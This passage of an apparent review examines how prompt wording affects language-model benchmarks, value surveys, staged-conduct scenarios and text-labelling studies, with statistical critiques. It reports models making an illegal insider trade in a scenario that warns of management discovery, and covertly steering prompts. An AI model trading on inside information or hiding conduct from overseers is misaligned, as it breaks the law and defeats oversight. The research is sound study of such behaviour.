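The study also doesn't show whether an irrelevant prompt chosen without a search would help, do nothing or do harm. The winning prompt was the best of about 96, while "think step by step" was a single fixed phrase that nobody had tuned for these models. Testing the winner on new questions guards against a lucky score, but it doesn't make the prompt typical of irrelevant prompts. Batorski and colleagues also collected random unrelated prompts, such as a request for a field note about restoring a lighthouse lens, but they only compared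 the wording of these prompts with the task and did not measure accuracy.

Most of the prompts did not transfer well. OLMo-3-7B solved 90% of GSM8K problems with the prompt found for it on that test. It solved 85% with the prompt found on another mathematics test, but only 14% with the one found on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. The MedQA prompt probably called for an option letter, which is useless when the answer is a number. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved only 38% of GSM8K problems with OLMo's GSM8K prompt, compared with 53% with its own. On MedQA, however, the two smaller models each scored only about two points lower with OLMo's prompt than with their own.

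The same search can produce prompts that steer answers in other ways, but how well they work depends on the target. Prompts about first breaths and opening moments led Qwen3.5-27B to choose option A on over 99% of GPQA questions, compared with 92% for a direct command to pick the first answer. But hints about a "singular, unyielding object", meant to make it answer arithmetic problems with a prime number, succeeded only 15% of the time, compared with 66% for a direct instruction to give a prime number.

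## Asking models about their values, preferences and conduct

Researchers also ask language models whether they agree with political statements, which of two outcomes they prefer, or what they would do in a staged dilemma. These questions have no correct answer. On a question about taxes or a choice between two baby names, the options may be almost equally likely, so a small change in the prompt can decide the answer.

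Another reason to expect problems, Kamal and colleagues suggest, is that a model may take the wording or the list of options as a cue about how it should respond. A changed answer also has different consequences on a political questionnaire than on a knowledge test, because it alters the beliefs that the researcher attributes to the model rather than the model's score.

### Factual and opinion questions compared

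To test whether opinions are less stable, Kamal and colleagues made the same seven kinds of change to factual and opinion questions. The factual questions came from MMLU, the school science test ARC and a test of cultural knowledge. The opinion questions came from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and ValueBench, a collection of items about values. Models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families had to choose one labelled option each time. The table gives their mean consistency.

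| Change | Opinion questions | Factual questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.328 | 0.485 | 0.157 |
| Format | 0.743 | 0.873 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.771 | 0.827 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.888 | 0.938 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.917 | 0.938 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.849 | 0.062 |

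Opinions were less stable under every kind of change, though the difference was negligible for synonyms. Most of the gap came from changes in how the question and its options appear on the page. Across both types of question, answers were least consistent when the option order changed (0.407) and most consistent when words were replaced with synonyms (0.936).

The option-order figures are probably wrong, or at least don't measure what they seem to. A model gives its most common answer to a question at least as often as the correct one, so average consistency can't be lower than accuracy. A consistency of 0.485 would mean that the models got fewer than half of the shuffled factual questions right. That is hard to believe of current models on school science, where Gemma-2 reached 90% in the tests by Hua and colleagues.

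A likely explanation is that the software compared letters instead of the texts beside them. Suppose a model always chooses the same text from four options, and the researcher presents them in the original order, in reverse, and with each option moved down one place. A text that starts at A appears at A, D and B, so its letter is different each time. Averaged over the four starting places, this stable model would get a consistency of 0.5, very close to the reported figure. A model that always answered "A" would get 1. Kamal and colleagues state that they converted substituted symbols back to the original options and tracked the correct answer when shuffling, but they don't say whether they converted the shuffled answers back before computing consistency. They also name only the model families, so very weak models are another possible explanation.

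Without the option-order results, average consistency is 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinions, so the main finding still holds, but with a smaller gap. It doesn't hold equally for every model. In separate tests of each model and dataset, the kind of change had the strongest effect on Qwen with ARC and the weakest with the Political Compass Test.

The changes to the prompts seem reasonable. The paraphrases, for example, rewrote the instruction. But the study ran each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so it didn't measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. With consistencies around 0.93, some of the disagreement might have appeared without any change to the prompt.

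### Surveys and personality questionnaires

Researchers also doubted surveys of earlier models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner examined the survey answers of 43 models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024). According to *GYROval*, the models favoured the option labelled "A" even when the order was random, and their answers were close to uniformly random after the researchers adjusted for such biases. In a survey with one fixed order, a model that always picked "A" would appear to hold opinions when it had expressed none. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues raised related doubts in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which Kamal and colleagues cite for the effects of paraphrasing and of forcing a model to choose.

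Comparisons between models seem more reliable than the scores themselves. *GYROval* gave twenty models pairs of defensible actions and counted how often each model chose the action at one end of a cultural scale, such as traditional versus secular. The models' ranking was stable across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even where scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. A researcher could therefore conclude that one model is more secular than another, but not that either is secular.

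Some of those shifts needn't be signs of inconsistency, because a new role or topic changes the question's meaning. A person might well answer differently as a judge than as a parent. Changes in language and temperature are better tests of consistency, and eleven of the twenty models were tested on them.

A questionnaire can also be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits that matter in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Earlier questionnaires used human traits, so a poor match between answers and behaviour might have meant only that those traits don't fit models. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations. Statistical analysis grouped the answers into five traits, and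 the models' scores were almost the same from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. Three judge models rated all of them. The people and the judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves barely tracked the human ratings:

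| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Guardedness is the most telling case because people rated it more reliably than any other trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. With only 25 models, the correlations for individual traits are imprecise, and even the one for verbosity could be zero. The average correlation is more informative because its 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.18.

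The form of the question also mattered. For each habit, Contreras wrote both statements to rate and short scenarios with four possible responses. The two forms ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The scenario scores are less precise because there were only five scenarios per habit, but a correlation this close to zero gives no sign that the two forms measure the same thing. Because the noise floor was low, a researcher who used only one form would have obtained a stable ranking and had no reason to doubt it.

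Checking models' self-descriptions against a judge model could mislead researchers. For responsiveness, the models' own scores correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely statistically significant in a single test, with no correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, a researcher who relied on judge models would have declared the questionnaire valid.

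### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of measuring values on the same 5,144 situations, which ranged from everyday dilemmas to decisions about deploying AI. It tested 22 open models in 35 configurations. Each model first rated every possible response separately, then chose between pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders, and finally wrote its own answer without seeing any options. Software translated the results into profiles of ten basic values, such as security and achievement, from a standard theory in psychology.

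In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight comparisons. When it answered in its own words, it wrote about legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging the three results would produce a profile that matched none of them.

Ratings generally predicted choices. Among the 17 configurations with enough usable data, the median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. The value profiles from ratings and from choices had a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation with free answers was lower, at 0.43 for ratings and 0.50 for choices. It was lowest for a separate 40-item values questionnaire, for which *GYROval* cites a median of 0.04.

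Part of the mismatch between ratings and free answers may come from the scoring rule. The main method for detecting values in free text found none in 47% of the answers, while each of four alternatives found some in at least 96%. No configuration met the study's standard for how many answers the method had to cover, so Chetvergov and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether ratings and free answers express the same values.

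Option order had a detectable effect in all 18 configurations that qualified for that test. Models chose option A between about 39% and 66% of the time, depending on the configuration, and the configurations split almost evenly between favouring A and favouring B. The models' preference for their own earlier answer over the ready-made responses was much stronger, and it persisted when the order changed. The study took one reply per prompt at temperature 0, so, like Kamal and colleagues' study, it did not measure how much replies vary when the same prompt is repeated.

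Forcing a choice can also hide a refusal. In another experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks that ranged from writing a poem to designing a lethal virus. In one version they could reply freely, and in the other the software accepted only a choice of one task. In both versions, the models rated the same tasks above doing nothing and the same ones below it, but the strength of their preferences often differed substantially. When free to reply, the models frequently declined to choose between two harmful tasks, while the forced version recorded a preference for one of them.

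### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

To test the effects of wording, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, produced fifty versions of one question. They started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it in repeated rounds. Five recent models then compared 200 pairs each of names, numbers and invented cities. Each pair appeared in both orders with every wording, so each model made 20,000 choices per type of item.

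All the models shared many strong preferences. Depending on the model, they chose the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time, and chose names popular for babies born in 2020 over less popular ones 65% to 75% of the time. Position had a large effect in only a few cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name in 82% of comparisons, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini chose the first and second names almost equally often.

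Wording changed the strength of the preferences and reversed some of them. The researchers sampled 400 choices per wording at temperature 1 and tested whether the differences between wordings were larger than chance would produce. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they report in most detail, the differences exceeded chance for all 21 preferences examined. The effects were partly consistent, because a wording that favoured the first option for names tended to do so for cities too.

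Some of the paraphrases changed the original question. One asked which of the two items the model "would put first", and Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly picked the one that came first in the alphabet, which is a sensible answer if the question is about ordering. But "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was sometimes an outlier too, even though it looks like a faithful paraphrase, and Blumer and colleagues offer no explanation. The fifty wordings therefore overstate the effect of pure paraphrase, but dropping the obvious misfits would not remove it.

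### The dispute over Utility Engineering

Preferences between names are harmless, but the same method can produce alarming results. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two outcomes, drawn from a set that included receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. The prompt described the two options as observations about the world, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and combined the answers.

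They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome $x$ a utility that varies around a mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model chose at random or in circles, no set of utilities would fit. The fit was good for large models and improved with capability, which led Mazeika and colleagues to conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models. Among other things, they reported that models would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania.

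The first dispute is over how to interpret order effects. Even leading models of the time sometimes gave the same letter when the two options were swapped. GPT-4o tended to do this with "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with "B". Critics took this to mean that the preferences were weak and that the experiment partly measured something other than preferences. The revised version of *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues in response that the models have learned to use a fixed letter to express indifference.

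Its main example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. So the model answers "A" regardless of order only when the two options are about equally attractive. The appendix also shows that utilities predict unseen choices better if the researcher averages over both orders, which turns a constant "A" into an even split between the options.

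This is good evidence that a model can have a preference despite an order effect. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned a way of expressing indifference, because an ordinary position or label bias would produce the same results. Such a bias also shows mainly when the options are close in value, and averaging over both orders would improve predictions in either case. The two explanations differ on whether GPT-4o has a preference at $3,000. It has none if the letter it chooses signals indifference, but if the choice reflects a bias, it may mildly prefer the car even though the average is 50%.

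The second dispute is about how models interpret the question. When a critic asked GPT-4o-mini to explain a choice of $30 over saving a stranger's life, the explanation treated the options as two pieces of news, with no sign that taking the money would let the person die. If models interpret the options this way, a preference between countries needn't reflect how they value the people there. This is because news that someone has recovered from a disease also reveals that they had it, which is a more worrying surprise in some places than in others.

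The critic then rewrote the options to state what would happen to both groups, so that saving 500 people of one religion explicitly meant the death of 600 of another. With this version, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities. Defenders of the study replied that the original prompts deliberately asked about news, and that spelling out the alternative changes which states of the world the options describe. They also argued that the phrase "who would otherwise die", which some versions included, made the choice clear enough.

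The claim about trading lives is not supported, whether or not the rewrite kept the question's meaning. If the meaning changed, the original question was not about a trade, and if it stayed the same, the size of the preference depends heavily on the wording.

The robustness checks in *Utility Engineering* don't settle this. They compared utilities across seven languages, different punctuation, rephrased questions and new option labels, and found high correlations for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But a correlation over a wide range of outcomes can stay high while small differences among a few of them change, and exchange rates magnify small differences. The study assumes that the utility of saving $N$ people from group $X$ follows a logarithmic curve:

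$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If two groups have the same slope $a$, the number of people from $X$ that equals one person from $Y$ is

$$\frac{N_X}{N_Y} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}.$$

In an invented case where $a = 0.5$ and $b_Y$ and $b_X$ differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. A new wording that halved the difference would lower the rate to about 3 to 1, and one that removed it would make the lives equal in value. Either change would have little effect on a correlation that also covers kayaks and asteroids. The ranking of very different outcomes may therefore be stable even though the exchange rates are not. The researchers have reported that letting the models reason first brings the rates much closer to 1.

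Critics also doubt that forced choices reveal how a model would act. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. The two ways of asking therefore agree to a fair degree, but both are hypothetical. Contreras's results give some reason for caution, since the models in that study described themselves very consistently but behaved differently.

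### Rewriting a scenario

Staged scenarios come closer to measuring conduct, because the model has to act within a story instead of describing itself. In one well-known scenario, from a 2024 study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, the model plays a trading agent at a struggling company. A colleague passes on a tip about a merger and warns that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered that the agent had used inside information. The researchers count how often the model makes the illegal trade.

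In a later experiment, researchers rewrote this scenario in 36 ways and ran each version 300 times with seven models. They changed the names of people and companies, the punctuation and layout, individual sentences or the entire text. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet never made the trade. The other four models, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families, often did. Three of these four never made the trade in one version but made it in 70% to 88% of runs in another.

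Chance can't explain such differences. With 300 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so the highest and lowest rates among 37 equivalent versions would typically be about 12 points apart. The researchers also measured chance variation directly by running the original scenario in six batches of 300, and the rate varied far less between batches than between the rewrites.

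It is less clear whether the rewrites kept the meaning. In the original, the tip comes from "a reliable source" and the stock "will skyrocket". In one full rewrite, the tip comes from "a contact", the stock "should jump significantly", and the merger becomes an acquisition. A trader might reasonably find the second tip less tempting. The law is the same in both versions, so an agent that respected it would refuse either way, but a model that weighs profit against risk has some reason to treat them differently. The researchers released the full set of rewrites only on request, to keep them out of training data, so it is harder for readers to judge the other rewrites.

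The clearest evidence comes from changing the company's name, which has no bearing on whether insider trading is acceptable. Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade in 43% of runs when it worked for Meridian Partners, 53% for Granite Capital, 77% for WhiteStone Inc (the original name) and 88% for Phoenix Asset Management.

All four models that made the trade did so more often in the published version than on average across the rewrites. The published version may contain cues that the rewrites lost, or the scenario and discussions of it may have been in the models' training data. Either way, testing only the published wording would have overestimated how often these models break the law. The three models that always refused show that not every model is sensitive to wording. For them, refusal may have been so much more likely than trading that no rewording could change the outcome, as with the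 correct answer to an easy question. A single scenario can't show whether they would be as consistent when the right action is less obvious.

In mid-2026, researchers on a much smaller project looked for the same effect in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had expected deeper changes, such as a new tone, to matter more than typos, and larger models to be more stable. Across 14 models and 26 variations, they found no clear support for either idea. The effects differed by model and by test.

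The design was unlikely to detect any but very large effects. The researchers ran each original prompt 20 times, which showed how much scores varied by chance, but they ran each variation only four times. The honesty and persuasion tests each used two base prompts and a yes-or-no score, so each variation had only eight replies and a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. Many models also scored near the top or bottom of the scale, which left little room for their scores to move further in that direction. In the sycophancy test, which used three prompts and a finer scale, almost all the models' scores varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt.

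The only consistent effect came from presenting the request as hypothetical, which made the models more sycophantic. This effect was stronger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for most of that trend. The hypothetical frame is also arguably the variation that changes the request's meaning most, since it implies that nothing real depends on the answer.

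## Using models to label text

When researchers use a model to label text, they still have to analyse the labels to get a result, whereas in the studies of values and conduct the model's answers were the result. For example, a political scientist might have a model mark each of 10,000 speeches as populist or not, run a regression to see whether one party gives more populist speeches, and publish the finding. A change in the prompt does damage if it alters that finding, and whether it does depends more on which labels change than on how many.

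### Current practice

*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviews 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025. In 27 of them, researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 tasks. Forty-seven of the tasks involved labelling or coding data, and the other three involved simulating survey respondents. Researchers most often used the model's output directly in their main analysis.

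For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one prompt, they asked whether a post was offensive without saying what counted as offensive. They gave detailed rules about what to include and exclude for only four tasks. They justified their prompts by citing instructions for human coders, earlier papers or small tests of a few alternatives. Desai and colleagues conclude that such choices often rest on intuition, or on examples that may not apply to a new task.

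The papers gave even less attention to the scoring rule, explaining for only six tasks how they turned replies into labels. One team discarded texts that triggered the provider's content filter, and another reran the model until it produced a number. Either practice could bias the results if the texts that models refuse to label differ from the rest.

The researchers reported no validation for eight tasks, five of which supplied data for a paper's main study. For most of the other tasks, they compared the model's labels with labels from people or from another program. Some of these comparisons were very small. In one, people labeled 50 of the 68,000 posts.

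### How a rewording can create a finding

An invented example shows why 50 may be too few. A researcher wants to know whether hostile posts are more common in group A or group B and has 1,000 posts from each. In both groups, 30% of the posts are actually hostile. The model catches 90% of the hostile posts. With the original prompt, it wrongly marks 5% of the harmless ones as hostile. A rewording raises this false-positive rate to 11%, but only in group B, perhaps because its members use more sarcasm.

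| | Group A, either prompt | Group B, original prompt | Group B, reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts caught | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Harmless posts wrongly marked | 35 of 700 | 35 of 700 | 77 of 700 |
| Share labelled hostile | 30.5% | 30.5% | 34.7% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.5% | 89.3% |

Accuracy over all 2,000 posts falls from 93.5% to 91.4%, which few researchers would worry about. But the groups now seem to differ by 4.2 points. The usual test divides this difference by its standard error, using the share of hostile labels in both groups together, 0.326:

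$$z = \frac{0.347 - 0.305}{\sqrt{0.326 \times 0.674 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 2.00$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.045. If the labels were correct and the groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the researcher would report a difference that doesn't exist.

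Checking 50 posts by hand, 25 from each group, would turn up about one false positive in group A and two in group B, too small a difference to support any conclusion. Labelling more posts with the model makes the difference caused by labelling error look more significant. With 10,000 posts per group and the same error rates, $z$ is about 6.3 and the p-value is below one in a billion, because extra data reduce the sampling error but not the labelling error.

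Errors that affect both groups equally do a different kind of harm. Let $\pi$ be the true share of hostile posts in a group, $s$ the share of hostile posts that the model catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share that it labels hostile is $s\pi + f(1-\pi)$. If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the measured difference is

$$(s - f)(\pi_B - \pi_A).$$

Equal error rates in the two groups therefore can't create a difference on average where none exists, but they shrink real differences. If the true shares are 30% and 35%, correct labels would give a p-value of 0.017, and the model's labels under the original prompt would give 0.043. If the rewording raises false positives to 11% in both groups, the p-value rises to 0.067 and the difference is no longer significant.

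Unequal errors occur in real research. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts for 19 themes. On ten of the themes, the models' errors depended on the interviewee's characteristics. For low educational ambition, the errors differed enough between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and of daughters, to reverse the sign of a relationship. A conventional classifier trained on the human codes had this problem with only one theme, so the interviews were not simply too hard to code. The study compared models, not wordings, so it doesn't show how often rewording a prompt causes such errors.

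### Risk and feasibility

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often research that uses model-labeled text reaches a wrong conclusion. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of configuration leads to a wrong conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the same data until one is significant. In LLM hacking, the choices come earlier, when the model produces the data.

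Let $\Phi$ be the set of reasonable configurations for a task, $\hat\theta(\phi)$ the conclusion that configuration $\phi$ leads to, and $\theta^*$ the correct conclusion. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{risk} = E_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat\theta(\phi)\neq\theta^*]\big), \qquad \text{feasibility of } \theta' = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } \phi\in\Phi \text{ gives } \hat\theta(\phi)=\theta'\big],$$

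where $\theta'$ is a particular wrong conclusion. Risk is the chance that an honest researcher who picks a reasonable configuration at random will be wrong. Feasibility is a matter of whether a dishonest one could get the desired result at all.

To estimate both, Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including stance detection, hate speech and political ideology. They ran 18 models with five to seven prompts per task and collected 13 million labels. They also drew up 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one of two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos or posts with and without a certain keyword. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with the labels from each configuration, using logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. They treated the results from the human labels as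 correct.

| Source of the labels | False positives where there is no difference | Real differences missed | Real differences reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

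The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where there is no real difference and one for those where there is. For GPT-4o, it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%. The share of published findings that are wrong would also depend on how many of the hypotheses researchers test are true, so this much-quoted figure is not an estimate of that share.

Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, a configuration had an F1 score of 0.93 and a risk of 50%. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or marks too many.) The worked example suggests how this can happen, and a test by Baumann and colleagues provides some direct evidence. They randomly corrupted the human labels until they had the same F1 score as a model's labels. For several models and tasks, the corrupted labels led to fewer wrong conclusions than the model's, which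 suggests that the model's errors differed between the groups. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by an average of 41%.

The benchmark is strict in that it counts a false positive if the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, although the two results are almost the same. The false-positive rate approached 70% when the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05. But errors stayed common far from that threshold too, and allowing for uncertainty in the human labels barely changed the estimates. The benchmark is lenient in another way, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, and a real project has to label those as well.

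Risk fell as models got larger, but by less at larger sizes. In the Llama family, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered it by 14 points, and going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by another 5. Collecting more human labels also lowered the risk. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models probably do better, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

The feasibility figures are higher. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. These figures allow a free choice among all 18 models, including the very small ones. With only the seven best models, the false-positive figure fell from 94.4% to 69.7%. None of these figures shows what changing the prompt alone could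 do, although the paper's abstract credits "just a handful of prompt paraphrases".

Like spread, feasibility can only grow as a researcher tries more configurations. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations. Ninety independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would produce at least one about 99% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{90} \approx 0.99$. Labellings of the same texts are not independent, but a feasibility of 94.4% is still unsurprising after so many attempts. The false-positive rate, which averages about 29% across the 18 models, is better evidence that the labels themselves are misleading. Feasibility still matters because a researcher can easily try 90 configurations and report only the one that gave the desired result, and readers could not tell that paper from an honest one.

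### Why prompts explain so little of the risk

Baumann and colleagues also report that two features of the prompt barely helped to predict wrong conclusions, which seems to contradict the evidence above. They fitted a regression to predict whether each combination of hypothesis, model and prompt would lead to a wrong conclusion. Using solved examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1% of the variance the regression explained, and giving detailed instructions for 0.01%. Whether the analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 56.6%, the task for 20.8%, and the distance from the significance threshold for 10.2%.

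The choice of wording can have a small effect on average and still have a large effect on each result. Suppose a researcher has five wordings and ten hypotheses, all false. The first wording gives false positives on hypotheses 1 and 2, the second on 3 and 4, and so on. Every wording is wrong about two of the ten hypotheses, so the choice of wording explains none of the variation in risk. But every hypothesis looks true under one of the wordings, so feasibility is 100%. The effect comes entirely from the interaction between wording and hypothesis. Similarly, the wording of Messing's judging prompt had almost no average effect but changed how strict particular judges were.

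The regression was also poorly suited to detecting effects of wording. It included the two broad features of the prompt but had no term for individual paraphrases. It also held the F1 score constant, so if a better prompt lowered the risk by making the labels more accurate, the benefit counted towards F1, which accounted for 7.7%. All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance, so the two prompt features account for about 0.02% of the total. The unexplained 85% includes any effects that particular prompts had on particular hypotheses.

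The result supports the modest claim that neither adding examples nor writing longer instructions reliably protects against wrong conclusions. It is not evidence that a given finding would hold if the prompt were reworded.

### Evidence that wording hardly matters

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) come to a much more favourable conclusion in *GPT as a measurement tool*. They present GABRIEL, a software package that sends texts to OpenAI's models with a standard prompt and returns a rating from 0 to 100 for any quality the researcher names, such as populism. Two of the three authors did the work at OpenAI.

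Researchers tested whether the wording of their standard prompt mattered by generating 100 versions of it in very different styles. One was a long imitation of archaic English, another read like a careless text message, and some had fewer than 100 words. With each version, a language model rated 300 passages from State of the Union addresses, the US president's annual speech to Congress, for ten qualities. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.90 with those from the standard prompt, ranging from 0.76 for isolationism to 0.98 for a focus on foreign policy. Short prompts did about as well as long ones.

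The definitions of the qualities mattered slightly more. When Asirvatham and colleagues reworded each definition in 100 ways and compared the ratings with those from a prompt that gave no definition, the average correlation was 0.87. The lowest was 0.64, for anger towards the other party. In slides for a May 2026 talk, they treat low correlations as a warning that a definition is ambiguous. Anger was also rare in the speeches, which may have lowered the correlation, because a few changed ratings have a large effect when almost all the others are near zero.

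Stable ratings would be of little use if the definition had no effect on them, so the researchers also tested whether changing the definition changed the ratings of artificial tweets. Tweets about plants and landscapes got an average rating of 50 for being pro-environment when the prompt gave no definition. When the definition restricted the term to clean energy, their average fell to 5, while tweets about clean energy stayed at 93. Here the model's ratings changed with the meaning of the prompt but mostly not with its style, as a good instrument's should.

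These correlations don't guarantee that different wordings lead to the same conclusions. A wording that added ten points to every rating would change neither the correlation nor the differences between groups. But errors that are more common in one group than another can change those differences while the correlation stays high. In the worked example, if the rewording only added the 42 false positives in group B, the labels from the two prompts would correlate at 0.95, which is higher than GABRIEL's average. Asirvatham and colleagues did not test whether different wordings led to different regression results.

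They did look for one likely source of unequal errors, a model guessing an answer from context. They had GPT rate reports on business rules in US counties for the strictness of environmental regulation, then used software to remove the passages about the environment and had GPT rate the reports again. A model that inferred strict regulation from a county's politics would have given similar ratings both times, but the ratings fell by 81%. Guessing may account for the remaining 19%, or the software may have missed some passages.

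Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested whether a codebook, the written instructions for human coders, also works as a prompt. Four models from early 2026 labelled texts from economics experiments, using either the full codebook or a minimal prompt that described each category in one line. One task was to decide whether a message contained a promise. The other two were to judge a player's level of strategic reasoning, a technical concept that the codebook explains with a formal theory. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 agreed with the human coders.

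| Prompt | Promises | Strategy in a voting game | Strategy in coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Full codebook without its examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full codebook with its examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

The 82–88% agreement that the paper highlights comes from the last row and applies only to GPT-5.4. The lowest figure among the other models was 68%. Information about the categories clearly helped most when the concept was unfamiliar, whereas for promises almost all of the improvement came from the examples.

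Çelebi and Penczynski then replaced the prompts' headings and bullet points with other layouts, and added or removed a role for the model and a sentence naming the type of experiment. The table shows the number of comparisons, across all models and tasks, in which accuracy changed significantly.

| Change | Minimal prompt | Full codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 12 of 48 (8 better, 4 worse) | 2 of 48 (1 better, 1 worse) |
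| Role or type of experiment | 18 of 36 (11 better, 7 worse) | 4 of 36 (3 better, 1 worse) |

With the full codebook, the changes to the prompt had almost no effect. With the minimal prompt, effects were common, but their direction varied between models and tasks. Not all of these changes were purely cosmetic, since the sentence about the experiment adds some information. Paraphrasing the prompt by translating it into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point when the prompt contained no examples. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to the prompt is probably an artefact of vague prompts and small models, which fits what Pecher and colleagues found with much shorter prompts.

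However, their statistical test can miss changes in the labels. It takes the texts that a model labels correctly under only one of the two prompts, and checks whether one prompt gives the correct label more often. It therefore finds no effect if as many labels change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Suppose that in the worked example the original prompt had produced 8% false positives in both groups, and the rewording changed this to 5% in group A and 11% in group B. Accuracy would be 91.4% with either prompt, so the test would show no effect, but the false difference between the groups would still appear.

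The study also used only texts on which two human coders had agreed, and its codebooks were unusually good. Çelebi and Penczynski note that codebooks elsewhere in the social sciences are often sparser. In the journal audit, researchers never defined the concept for 29 of the tasks, and those tasks look much more like the minimal prompt than the full codebook.

### Why the studies disagree

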